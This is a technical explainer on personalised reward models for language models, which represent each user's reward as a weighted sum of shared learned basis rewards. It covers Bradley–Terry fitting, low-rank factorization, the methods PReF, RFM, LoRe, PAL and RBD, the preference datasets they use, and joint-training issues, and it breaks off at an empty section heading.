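# Personal reward models built from shared basis rewards and per-user weights

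## Why and how one person's reward is written as a weighted sum of shared rewards

A reward model assigns a number, the reward, to a language model's response. Developers use the reward as a stand-in for human judgement, so a higher reward should mean that people like the response better. Most reward models give a response the same reward for everybody, but a personal reward model can score the same response high for one reader and low for another.

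Some personal reward models write each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared scoring functions. Developers fit a small set of these functions to the pooled choices of many people, and describe each person by a short list of weights, one per function. Film recommenders work similarly, describing each viewer by their taste for a few hidden factors. A new user only has to make enough choices to determine a handful of weights. Researchers disagree about whether the personal weights predict real people's choices any better than a single shared reward. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable gain on two datasets of human choices.

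### How a reward model learns from choices

Personal reward models are learned from preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a given person preferred. Comparisons have an advantage over numerical ratings because people use rating scales differently. Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, point out that ratings can vary widely even between people who share the same preferences.

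To get from choices to rewards, researchers mostly use a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂, given the prompt x, depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher is preferred with probability 0.73, and one whose reward is three points higher with probability 0.95. Adding ten points to both rewards leaves the probability the same. The rule also allows for inconsistent choices, since the response with the lower reward is still preferred some of the time.

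Fitting a reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Training does this by minimising the sum, over all pairs, of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A pair with d = 1.5 adds 0.20 to the sum, while a pair with d = −1.5 adds 1.70. Training therefore raises the rewards of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, most strongly for the pairs the model gets most wrong.

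Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. In both cases, mistakes in the reward model affect the responses people read.

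### One reward for people who disagree

Ordinary reward model fitting treats every comparison as if it came from the same judge. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a subjective question to which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or it can give each answer in proportion to its support, which leaves every user unhappy about half the time.

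The problem is not visible in the fitted reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two rewards need to differ by only 0.04 to reproduce a 51% share, and a population in which everyone was close to indifferent would produce the same figure.

Barreto and colleagues also illustrate this with a game in which a player picks one of two responses and a random person judges the pick. Let p_u be the probability that user u prefers the first response. A player who doesn't know the judge does best by picking the overall favourite, with an expected score of max(mean of p_u, 1 − mean of p_u). If the player learns who the judge is before picking, the expected score becomes the mean of max(p_u, 1 − p_u), which is never lower. If 51% of people always prefer one response and 49% always prefer the other, the score rises from 0.51 to 1, but if everybody leans the same way, it doesn't change. A personal reward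 therefore helps only where people disagree. Barreto and colleagues add that when people all agree, a model with personal parameters may need more data to reach the same accuracy.

There is good evidence that people disagree about which responses they prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had selected most of the response sets to contrast traditional with secular values, or an emphasis on security with one on self-expression. In all five countries preferences peaked near the middle, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. In the paper's example, some users who tell a chatbot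 they are struggling with a loss want a reply that affirms their faith, while others want a secular one. By default, however, the 21 language models that the team tested leaned almost uniformly towards secular and self-expressive answers, and choices among such similar responses reveal little of this disagreement.

A separate reward model for each person would capture these differences, but it would need more comparisons than people are likely to supply. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that a model trained only on one simulated user's answers needed over 500 of them to reach its full performance. Zhang and colleagues counted a median of 19 comparisons per participant in PRISM, a leading dataset of real people's choices. Grouping people by demographics or personality requires less data, but Bose, Xiong and colleagues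 (2025) argue in *LoRe* that it can miss differences within a group.

### The weighted sum

The way between these options is to share the scoring functions and personalise only the mix. Let φ_1, …, φ_K be K basis reward functions, or bases for short. Each gives a score φ_k(x, y) to a response y to the prompt x, and this score is the same for all users. User u has K weights, w_u1 to w_uK, and the user's reward is

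r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y) = Σ_k w_uk φ_k(x, y).

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards. That difference is a weighted sum of the entries in the basis difference, which is one response's list of K basis scores minus the other's.

If one basis scores concision and another scores warmth, a pair of responses has a basis difference of (2, −1) when the first response is two points more concise and one point less warm than the second. User A has weights (1, 0.5) and cares mainly about concision. A's reward gap is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5, so A prefers the first response with probability σ(1.5) = 0.82. User B has weights (0.2, 1), so B's reward gap is 0.2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = −0.6, and B prefers the first response with probability σ(−0.6) = 0.35.

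If we replace both users' weights with their average, (0.6, 0.75), the gap becomes 0.45 and the model predicts 0.61 for both A and B. This is 21 percentage points too low for A and 26 too high for B, who is more likely to prefer the second response. Giving both users the first response matches their preference 59% of the time on average. Giving B the second response instead raises this to 73%.

The labels "concision" and "warmth" are used only for the example. Fitted basis rewards have no names, and people don't have to state their criteria, because they only choose between responses. Papers differ on which weights they allow, such as whether a weight can be negative.

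The number of bases K determines how personal the model can be. With a single basis and the same weight for everyone, the formula reduces to the ordinary reward model. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many bases, the model may in effect split into a separate reward model for each person and lose the saving in data.

### From film catalogues to free text

The model can also take the form of a table, with one row for each user and one column for each response. Suppose that the two responses of the example score (3, 1) and (1, 2) on the two bases, and that a third response to the same prompt scores (0, 3). The rewards are then:

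| | First response (3, 1) | Second response (1, 2) | Third response (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A (1, 0.5) | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| User B (0.2, 1) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Each entry is the sum of its column's scores, weighted by its row's weights. The full users-by-responses matrix is therefore the product of two thin matrices, one with K numbers per user and the other with K numbers per response. Factoring the matrix this way doesn't reduce the number of values needed for two users and three responses. But a matrix for 1,000 users and 10,000 responses has ten million entries, and with five bases, 55,000 numbers generate all of them. Such a matrix has low rank, here at most K.

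Low rank lets people's choices inform each other. Someone who has compared only a few items has a mostly blank row. Other users' rows help estimate the column scores, and that person's few comparisons then largely determine the K weights used to fill in the rest of the row.

Recommender research calls this problem collaborative ranking. Lu and Negahban objected that the usual methods for combining preferences produce one ranking for everyone, although advertisements, search results and film recommendations call for individual ones. They assumed Bradley–Terry choices and a low-rank matrix, and proved that the number of comparisons needed to estimate the matrix is of the same order as the number of explicit ratings needed in the older rating problem. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, made the same assumptions, on the intuition that all users judge items by a small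 set of common features. They showed that, if the numbers of users and items grow in step, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows in proportion to the rank and to the squared logarithm of the number of items. If each user is modelled separately, it grows slightly faster than the number of items.

In March and April 2025, three groups proposed nearly the same architecture for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind call theirs the reward-feature model (RFM), and Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe (low-rank reward modeling). Bose and colleagues cite Park and colleagues, as well as Lu and Negahban, as the origin of their matrix. Barreto and colleagues describe the other two papers as concurrent proposals of the same architecture with a different emphasis. In their own paper,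 they analyse how accuracy depends on the number of people and comparisons, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues concentrate on making training stable and choosing informative questions for a new user.

Before PReF, RFM and LoRe, developers had already combined separate rewards for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness into a weighted sum with adjustable weights. That work took the reward functions as given and required someone to state the weights. PReF, RFM and LoRe infer both the reward functions and the weights from people's choices.

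The recommender's algorithms do not carry over directly to language models, which have no catalogue of items. A film service can learn K numbers for each film from the viewers who have compared it with others, but prompts and responses are practically unlimited in number. Bose and colleagues put the vocabulary of current models at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the length of text they can handle at 2,048 to 2 million tokens. Even the smallest of these vocabularies allows about a billion texts of two tokens. Almost every new response is therefore a column that nobody has judged, and a recommender that stores its scores by column has none for it.

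The bases must be functions of text so that they can score new responses as well as those in the training data. A neural network takes the prompt and the response as input and outputs K scores, one for each basis. The user's side of the factorization stays the same, so each person is still represented by K weights.

### Whose choices the models learn from

According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reports experiments on personalised fine-tuning, few datasets are suitable for personalised preference learning. The data must identify who made each comparison, though the IDs can be anonymous, and must include several comparisons from each person.

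Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants through the online platform Prolific for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics, though many conversations began with a nudge towards personal values or controversial subjects. They rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. Researchers later convert these scores into preference pairs. In the first turn, participants saw responses from up to four models. In later turns, they saw two responses from the model they had rated highest, and these were more alike than the first-turn responses. Because participants wrote their own prompts, only one person rated the responses to each prompt.

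Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment partly to fill that gap. Its 3,603 paid annotators come from the same five countries as the separate survey of 15,000 people. They made 233,319 comparisons, each time choosing one of four responses, and 2,582 of the prompts have at least ten annotators each. To make the responses differ, the researchers instructed a language model to write several at once that represent diverse values. Each choice yields three preference pairs, which match the chosen response with each of the three rejected ones. For their main accuracy tests, Eldagla and colleagues used 1,029 PRISM participants and 200 Community Alignment annotators who worked in English and had a median of 225 pairs each.

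The Reddit TL;DR dataset contains workers' choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. Bose and colleagues kept the 40 workers who had made at least 50 comparisons. These workers labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average, so the dataset has many comparisons per person but very few people.

The remaining choices come from simulated users. PersonalLLM has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, and ten existing reward models have scored every response. Bose and colleagues created each user by drawing random weights for the ten scores, then recorded that user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a pair. Half of the users were "seen" users, whose comparisons are used to train the bases and weights jointly, and the other half were "unseen" users, who are added only after that training.

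Barreto and colleagues took prompts and responses from the public dataset UltraFeedback and defined 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. A simulated rater likes or dislikes each feature, which allows 2^13 = 8,192 different raters, and always picks the response with the higher total. In both designs, each simulated person's reward is a weighted sum of shared scores by construction. Success with them therefore shows that a method can recover such a structure, but not whether real people have it.

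PReF's Attributes data do not have that formula built in. Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven attributes with two opposite traits each, such as verbose against concise or formal against informal. Each combination of two traits from different attributes makes one user, which gives 84 users. For each user, the language model GPT-4o chose between two responses to each of the same 100 prompts. The team also used GPT-4o to relabel PRISM, because their training method needs several people to judge the same pair. GPT-4o based these choices on the participants' written profiles, so PReF's results on PRISM concern simulated users with real people's profiles.

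| Dataset | Who supplied the choices | How many |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 68,371 rated responses; median of 19 comparisons per person |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators in five countries | 233,319 comparisons; median of 67 per person |
| Reddit TL;DR, as used for LoRe | 40 workers | About 4,000 pairs per person |
| PersonalLLM, as used for LoRe | 2,000 simulated users, each a random mix of ten reward models | 45 pairs per seen user for training, 9 per unseen user for adaptation |
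| Attributes (PReF) | 84 simulated users, played by GPT-4o | 100 pairs per user |
| PRISM, relabelled for PReF | GPT-4o in the role of PRISM participants | About 110,000 choices, 50 users per pair |
| UltraFeedback with RFM's simulated raters | A formula over 13 text features; 20 to 100 training raters and 500 unseen users | 60,829 training pairs and 985 test pairs |

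## The form of the basis functions and of the weights

Writing a reward as a weighted sum does not settle what computes the basis scores or which values the weights may take. LoRe, PReF and RFM differ on both, and two methods from 2026 add further variants. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduced Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which also estimates how uncertain each user's weights are. Eldagla and colleagues built Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) on LoRe's model, mainly to separate what users share from what is personal.

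### What computes the bases

Inside a language model, a text becomes a long list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary reward model, the last layer multiplies each entry of this list by a coefficient and adds up the results to get a single reward. The cheapest way to get K scores is to give that layer K outputs and freeze the rest of the model. Each basis then has its own list of coefficients, v_k, and its score is

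φ_k(x, y) = v_k · e(x, y),

where e(x, y) is the embedding of the prompt and response, and the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up.

Bose and colleagues used this linear form in their LoRe experiments, on 4,096-entry embeddings from a pretrained reward model, and RBD uses it too. The form is limited because each user's reward is also a linear function of the embedding, with coefficients Σ_k w_uk v_k. Whatever the weights, the reward can't respond to a quality that no linear function of the embedding captures.

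Bose and colleagues describe two more flexible options. A small neural network on top of the frozen embeddings can combine their entries non-linearly. Developers can also adjust the model's earlier layers with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large parameter matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

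PReF, RFM and VRF instead train the language model itself. PReF adds a linear layer with K outputs to a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and RFM replaces the final layer of Gemma 1.1 2B with such a layer. VRF adds a two-layer network to Qwen3-0.6B. The first layer shrinks the embedding to a quarter of its length, and the second outputs the K scores.

With ten bases and 1,000 training users, the approximate numbers of trainable parameters are:

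| What computes the bases | Shared parameters | Weights of all 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map on frozen embeddings (LoRe) | 40,960 | 10,000 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 512 units on the same embeddings | 2.1 million | 10,000 |
| Fine-tuned language model (PReF) | 0.5 billion | 10,000 |
| Fine-tuned language model (RFM) | 2 billion | 10,000 |

A separate linear reward for each of the 1,000 users would take 4,096,000 coefficients, about 80 times LoRe's total of 50,960. In every row of the table, a new user adds only ten numbers.

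It is unclear how much the larger models gain. Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained without regard to who made each choice, and refitted its final layer to each new simulated user from ten comparisons. This did not improve its predictions of those users' choices, while RFM was right about 70% of the time. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without telling users apart cannot capture how people differ. LoRe's embeddings also come from an ordinary reward model, so this result could count against them. But the refitted model had to learn a whole final layer from ten comparisons, whereas LoRe first uses the training users' choices to narrow the embedding down to K directions. The test doesn't show whether the refitted model did poorly because of its features or because it had to learn a whole layer from so few comparisons.

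A larger language model seems to help only a little. When Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's 0.6-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one, using LoRA for both, accuracy on PRISM rose from 60.9% to 61.6% and training time rose from 81 to 447 minutes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that larger models gave better bases on their relabelled version of PRISM, but that the gap narrowed as the training data grew.

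The best number of bases has usually been small. PReF gained little beyond six bases when each new user supplied 40 comparisons, and VRF did best with eight or twelve, depending on the dataset. RFM needed more bases. With 32, it performed almost equally well for similar and very different simulated raters, whose choices depended on 13 text features.

### Positive and negative weights

LoRe restricts each user's weights to the simplex, so they are non-negative and sum to one. A user might put 70% of their weight on basis one and 30% on basis two, but a high score on a basis cannot count against a response. VRF has the same restriction. It places users and bases in a common space and gives each user more weight on the bases closer to them. PReF, RFM and RBD allow any real weights, so a user who dislikes what a basis rewards can have a negative weight on it.

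Under the simplex constraint, a user's reward gap between two responses is a weighted average of the gaps under each basis function. If every basis function scores the first response higher, so does every user's reward function. With a single basis function, the weight must be 1, which leaves an ordinary reward model.

Dropping the sum-to-one rule while keeping the weights non-negative does not fix this. Suppose there is only one basis function, and it scores the first response d > 0 points higher than the second. User u's reward gap is then w_u d, which is positive for every positive w_u. Someone with the opposite taste needs a negative gap, which requires a negative weight.

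A second basis can take the place of the minus sign. If the bases are φ and its mirror image −φ, a user with non-negative weights a and b has the reward

aφ + b(−φ) = (a − b)φ.

Any signed weight c can be written as a − b, where a and b are non-negative. If c is positive, a = c and b = 0; if c is negative, a = 0 and b = −c. So signed weights on v give the same rewards as non-negative weights on v and −v. If a and b must also sum to one, a − b can only range from −1 to 1. Both tastes are still possible, but the size of φ limits their strength.

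With more bases, there is no need to mirror each one. It is enough to add a single basis equal to −(φ_1 + … + φ_K). For any signed weights c_1, …, c_K whose most negative value is −m, we can add m to every weight and give the extra basis weight m:

Σ_k (c_k + m) φ_k − m Σ_k φ_k = Σ_k c_k φ_k.

The new weights are all non-negative and the reward is unchanged. Ruling out negative weights therefore requires at most one extra basis, which matters a great deal when K is 1 and much less when K is 10.

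Eldagla and colleagues tested this with 60 simulated users. Each user liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and all users judged responses from the same pool of 1,200. Users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the distinct pairs. The researchers measured held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training for which the model ranks the preferred response higher. With one basis, LoRe scored 0.509, close to chance, while RBD scored 0.890. With two bases, LoRe scored 0.888.

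The result matches the algebra, but the simulated users had likes and dislikes built in, so it is little evidence of how often real people need negative weights. One signed basis can rank responses only in one order or its exact reverse. That was enough for 89% of the comparisons, so these users must have disagreed mostly along a single axis. On the real choices in Community Alignment, one-basis RBD gave a user a negative total weight in only 13 of 1,000 fits.

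### What the sum-to-one rule does to consistency

In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a user's weights determines how consistently that user chooses. User A from the earlier example has weights (1, 0.5) on concision and warmth. User C has weights (2, 1), which are in the same ratio. On the pair with basis difference (2, −1), A's reward gap is 1.5 and C's is 3, so A picks the first response 82% of the time and C picks it 95% of the time.

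If the weights must sum to one, both users' weights become (0.67, 0.33), and the model predicts the same probability for A and C. Rescaling the bases can correct the prediction for one user but not for both. The rule therefore removes differences in how consistently people with the same tastes choose. The model can recover these differences by using an extra basis. For example, if one basis gives every response the same score, A's weight on it can be larger than C's, which shrinks A's reward gaps.

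Held-out accuracy does not measure this loss, because it depends only on which response has the higher reward. The predicted probabilities do change, and a model that gets them wrong will be overconfident about some users and underconfident about others.

VRF keeps the simplex but adjusts its confidence according to how widely the bases disagree about a pair, treating the user's weights as probabilities. For weights (0.67, 0.33) and basis difference (2, −1), the average gap is 1 and the variance of the gaps is 2. VRF divides the average gap by √(1 + π × 2/8), which lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.68. For a user with all the weight on one basis, the variance is zero and the prediction doesn't change. The adjustment moves predictions closer to 0.5 for users with mixed tastes, but A and C still get the same predictions if they have the same weights.

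### Separating the shared part from the personal part

People who disagree about some responses can still have much in common, and a single list of weights per user mixes the two. RBD writes each user's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everybody and δ_u is user u's deviation from it. The reward splits in the same way, into a population direction Σ_k w̄_k φ_k and a personal part Σ_k δ_uk φ_k.

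In the earlier example, the average weights of users A and B, (0.6, 0.75), can serve as w̄. A's deviation from w̄ is then (0.4, −0.25), and B's is (−0.4, 0.25). A's deviation raises the shared reward gap from 0.45 to 1.5, and B's lowers it to −0.6.

The split doesn't let the model express any rewards that signed weights couldn't. It also isn't unique, because adding an amount to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u leaves everyone's reward unchanged. RBD resolves this by penalising large deviations much more heavily than a large shared part, so nearly everything users have in common ends up in w̄.

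The split makes it possible to measure what personalisation contributes. After training, Eldagla and colleagues set every δ_u to zero and score the held-out comparisons again. The drop in accuracy is the contribution of the personal part. Comparing a personal model with an off-the-shelf reward model does not isolate this contribution, because the personal model may be more accurate only because it has learned what most people in the dataset like. A related check is to predict one user's choices with another user's reward. For the simulated users, this lowered accuracy by 0.40 on average compared with using their own reward.

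Both measures are based on accuracy, so the personal part affects them only when it changes which response ranks higher. In the example, removing the deviations reverses the prediction for B. For A, it only lowers the probability of choosing the first response from 0.82 to 0.61, so accuracy stays the same.

### Distance from an ideal point

A user may like answers of about 300 words and find both 100 and 900 words worse. If length is the only basis function, no weight gives this ranking, because a positive weight always ranks the longest answer first and a negative weight always ranks the shortest first.

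*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) models such tastes with the ideal-point model, which Coombs proposed in psychology. Each user has an ideal point in a space of responses and prefers the response closer to it. PAL learns the space and K prototype points that all users share. A user's ideal point is a mixture of the prototypes, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

In the variant called Model A, the reward is effectively minus the squared distance between the response and the ideal point. If f is the response's position in the learned space and a_u the user's ideal point, then

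−‖f − a_u‖² = −‖f‖² + 2 f · a_u − ‖a_u‖².

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels. The first term is the same for all users. The middle term, 2 f · a_u, is a weighted sum of the coordinates of f, with user-specific weights. Distance scoring is therefore also a weighted sum, but it needs one basis for each dimension of the learned space, plus one for the shared term. In the length example, the two bases would be length and squared length.

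PAL's Model A mixes the K prototypes and then passes the mixture through a neural network to get a_u, so it does not generally reduce to a weighted sum of only K bases. If the network were linear, passing each prototype through it and then mixing the outputs would give the same a_u, and the K mixture weights would serve directly as user weights.

Model B does reduce to K bases. Here the ideal point depends on the prompt. Each prototype is a function g_k that maps the prompt x to a point, and the user's ideal point is Σ_k w_uk g_k(x). Model B scores a response by its angle to the ideal point, computed as a dot product instead of a distance:

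(Σ_k w_uk g_k(x)) · f(y) = Σ_k w_uk (g_k(x) · f(y)).

The right-hand side is the usual weighted sum, with φ_k(x, y) = g_k(x) · f(y), so Bose and colleagues describe Model B as a special case of LoRe's formula. Model B is more restricted because f takes only the response as input, while LoRe's embeddings come from a model that processes the prompt and response together.

PAL has more trainable parameters than LoRe with linear bases because it uses neural networks. For ten prototypes and 1,000 users, PAL has 2.4 million by Bose and colleagues' formula, about 47 times as many as LoRe.

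Chen and colleagues tested Model B on simulated users who each had one interest, such as art or maths, and agreed only with statements that matched it. With enough users and comparisons, accuracy on new statements approached 100% as the number of prototypes reached the number of interests. This test is easy for PAL because each user matches a single prototype exactly.

Papers that compare their methods with PAL don't always use the distance model. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) implements PAL as a dot product between the response's embedding and the user's mixture of prototypes. That version is a weighted sum with simplex weights, so the paper's comparison with PAL doesn't test whether distances work better.

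### What fixed weights cannot express

A person may want short answers to coding questions and long ones to medical questions. Fixed weights can capture this because every basis takes the prompt as input. If everybody had this taste, a single basis could reward brevity for code and detail for medicine. But if people differ in how their tastes change with the topic, the model needs separate bases for brevity in code and brevity in medicine, and similarly for other qualities. Five qualities that vary independently across ten topics require 50 bases, and a new user must supply comparisons on all ten topics to determine the weights.

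Some methods let the weights change with the prompt instead. *MiCRo* (2025) first learns several shared reward functions, then trains a second network, called a router, to set their weights from the prompt and further context, such as the user's instructions, demographics or earlier interactions. The weights for a medical question can then differ from those for a coding question without any new bases. However, the router needs informative context, whereas LoRe, PReF and RFM need only the user's choices. Lee and colleagues list adapting VRF's weights to the query and to changing preferences as future work.

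*EXACT* (2026) describes a user by explicit attributes and retrieves the ones relevant to the current prompt. Its analysis assumes that a user's prompts cluster by topic. If the clusters are far enough apart, retrieval finds the right topic with high probability, and the estimate no longer mixes in preferences from unrelated topics. But each estimate also rests on fewer examples, since only those from the matching topic count.

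Tastes can also combine in ways that a weighted sum doesn't capture. Suppose someone enjoys a joke in a short reply but finds it annoying in a long one. If one basis measures humour and another measures length, a joke changes the reward by the same amount in both replies, so no weights fit this person. A weighted sum also can't treat a factual error as disqualifying, because enough warmth or clarity will always make up for it.

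A basis that rewards jokes only in short replies would solve the first problem. This is the usual defence of linear models. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) cites Ng and Russell's argument from 2000 that linear rewards are generally sufficient because the basis functions can handle the non-linear parts. But when the bases are learned, one of the K bases will represent such a combination only if it matters to enough training users. A new user with an unusual combination of tastes gets the closest mix of the existing bases.

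Other methods do not combine basis rewards in a fixed sum. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each user a personal LoRA correction to the reward model's parameters. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, one shared by all users and one personal. Because it acts inside the network, the reward need not be linear in the personal parameters. But each user has many more of these parameters, for example 32,768 for a rank-8 correction to a matrix with 4,096 columns. Liu and colleagues report 74.65% accuracy on Reddit TL;DR with Llama-3 8B, against 73.25% for the best earlier method they compared.

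*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the list of weights with a small set of parameters that the reward model updates from the user's past choices each time it is used. These "fast weights" act as a memory from which the model retrieves what is relevant to the response it is scoring. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses text instead of numerical weights. A language model uses the user's history and stated criteria to write a description of the user for the current situation and a scoring guide, then scores the responses based on both.

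Barreto and colleagues chose a linear model despite its limits, partly because a new user's weights are then easy to fit reliably from a few comparisons. They also tested two non-linear alternatives, which put networks with three or five hidden layers on a frozen language model. With ten comparisons per new user, both predicted choices poorly, probably because they had too many parameters for so little data. The simulated users in this test were designed to have linear tastes, so the extra flexibility could not have helped much.

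## Learning the bases and the training users' weights together

Joint training estimates the basis functions and the users' weights from the same record of choices. Because each estimate depends on the other, the fit is less stable than that of an ordinary reward model.

### The objective and a training run

Joint training minimises the same loss as ordinary reward model training, but with the personal reward in place of the shared one. If user u chose response y⁺ over y⁻, the pair's basis difference is Δφ = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) and the user's reward gap is w_u · Δφ. The total loss is

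L(θ, w_1, …, w_N) = Σ_u Σ_(pairs of u) log(1 + e^(−w_u · Δφ)),

where θ stands for the parameters that compute the bases and N is the number of training users. Minimising L is the same as maximising the joint likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to all the recorded choices together.

Each training record contains a prompt, two responses, the choice and the ID of the user who made it. Training usually starts from random user weights and a random output layer. At each step, the program takes a batch of records, computes the K scores of every response, looks up each user's weights and calculates the reward gap between the two responses in each record. It then adjusts the weights and the bases to make the recorded choices more probable.

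Let p be the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, and η the step size. Gradient descent adds η(1 − p)Δφ to the user's weights and pushes the basis difference Δφ in the direction of η(1 − p)w_u. As in ordinary training, the changes are largest when p is small. Each pair changes only one user's weights, but it also changes the bases that all users share.

In the earlier example, user B has weights (0.2, 1) on concision and warmth. For a pair with basis difference (2, −1), the model gives B a probability of 0.35 of choosing the first response. Suppose B chooses it anyway. If η is 0.1 and the basis difference can move freely, B's weights become (0.33, 0.94) and the basis difference becomes (2.01, −0.94). The probability of B's choice rises to 0.45. The model now gives B a higher weight on concision and rates the first response as slightly warmer than before. Later steps on B's other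 choices and on other people's choices between similar responses strengthen or undo these changes.

Barreto and colleagues trained RFM for 6,000 steps of 32 pairs each, about three passes through UltraFeedback's training pairs. Each time a pair came up, they picked one of the simulated training raters (60 in the standard setting) at random and computed that rater's choice. They also held out a tenth of the training data and used the error on it to select the model for adaptation. With 32 bases, training produces a network that scores any text on 32 features and a 60-by-32 table of weights. Only the network can be reused for new users, because each row of the table holds one training rater's weights.

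### Why the starting point matters

With the bases fixed, the reward gap is linear in the weights, so fitting each user is a separate logistic regression. This problem is convex, so any local minimum of the loss is also a global one. With the weights fixed, if the bases are linear in a frozen embedding, the gap is linear in the bases' coefficients. Fitting the bases is then also a logistic regression, with 4,096 × K coefficients for LoRe. If a neural network computes the bases, fitting them is not a convex problem.

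The joint problem is not convex even in the smallest case, with one user who has a single weight w and one pair with a single basis difference v. The loss is log(1 + e^(−wv)), which is 0.31 at both w = v = 1 and w = v = −1, but 0.69 halfway between them, at w = v = 0. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends.

The two solutions in this example make the same predictions, so it doesn't matter which one training reaches. Larger problems can also have local minima with worse predictions. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training was sensitive to the starting values and warn that it can produce uninformative user weights.

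Training can fail to correct a bad starting point. For example, if a model's two bases start out identical and each user's two weights start out equal, every step changes both bases by the same amount and both of a user's weights by the same amount. The bases stay identical however long training lasts, so the model in effect has one basis. Random starting values prevent this by making the bases differ, but different random values can lead to different results.

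Alternating optimization solves the two simpler problems in turn, fitting the weights with the bases fixed, then the bases with the weights fixed, and repeating. If each step finds its minimum, the loss never rises. But the procedure can still stop short of the best solution, at a point where changing only the weights or only the bases doesn't reduce the loss. In the small example, w = v = 0 is such a point because changing one number has no effect while the other is zero. LoRe's released code alternates, while RBD updates the bases and weights at the same time.

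Eldagla and colleagues scale the starting values so that RBD's initial reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1. With 4,096-entry embeddings, the gaps could otherwise be so large that the logistic function is almost flat and the gradients vanish.

During the tuning of RBD, changing only the starting values shifted validation accuracy by about 0.03 in either direction, while accuracy differed by about 0.001 between neighbouring penalty settings. Every configuration in the comparison therefore used the same starting values. A shift of 0.03 is as large as RBD's advantage over the pretrained reward model on Community Alignment, so comparing two methods on one run each could easily make the worse one look better.

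Runs that had converged agreed much more closely. Over ten random seeds, their population directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means the same direction. This is probably because RBD's personal part was very small on the real data, so the fit was close to a single logistic regression, which is convex.

### How much each user counts

Some people supply many more comparisons than others, and the methods differ in how they handle this. LoRe averages the loss within each user before adding up the users, while RBD pools all the pairs:

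LoRe: Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ_(pairs of u) log(1 + e^(−w_u · Δφ))

RBD: (1/n) Σ_u Σ_(pairs of u) log(1 + e^(−w_u · Δφ))

Here n_u is the number of pairs from user u, and n is the total number of pairs. PReF also pools the pairs, while VRF averages within each user.

Suppose one person has made 200 comparisons and another 20. Pooling gives the first person ten times as much influence on the bases, so the bases may mostly describe the tastes of active users. Averaging gives both people the same influence, but each comparison by the second person then counts as much as ten by the first, which gives small, noisy samples more influence.

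If the bases are fixed and there is no penalty, the choice has no effect on a user's own weights, because dividing the loss by a constant doesn't change which weights minimize it. A penalty changes this. RBD divides the loss by the number of pairs but divides the penalty on personal deviations by the number of users. If someone has supplied twice the average number of pairs, their data counts twice as much relative to the penalty as an average user's. Users with few pairs therefore stay closer to the population's weights.

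In LoRe's experiments on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR, all seen users supplied the same number of training pairs, so the two rules were equivalent. The rules can differ on Community Alignment, where Eldagla and colleagues included annotators with as few as 50 pairs.

### PReF's starting point

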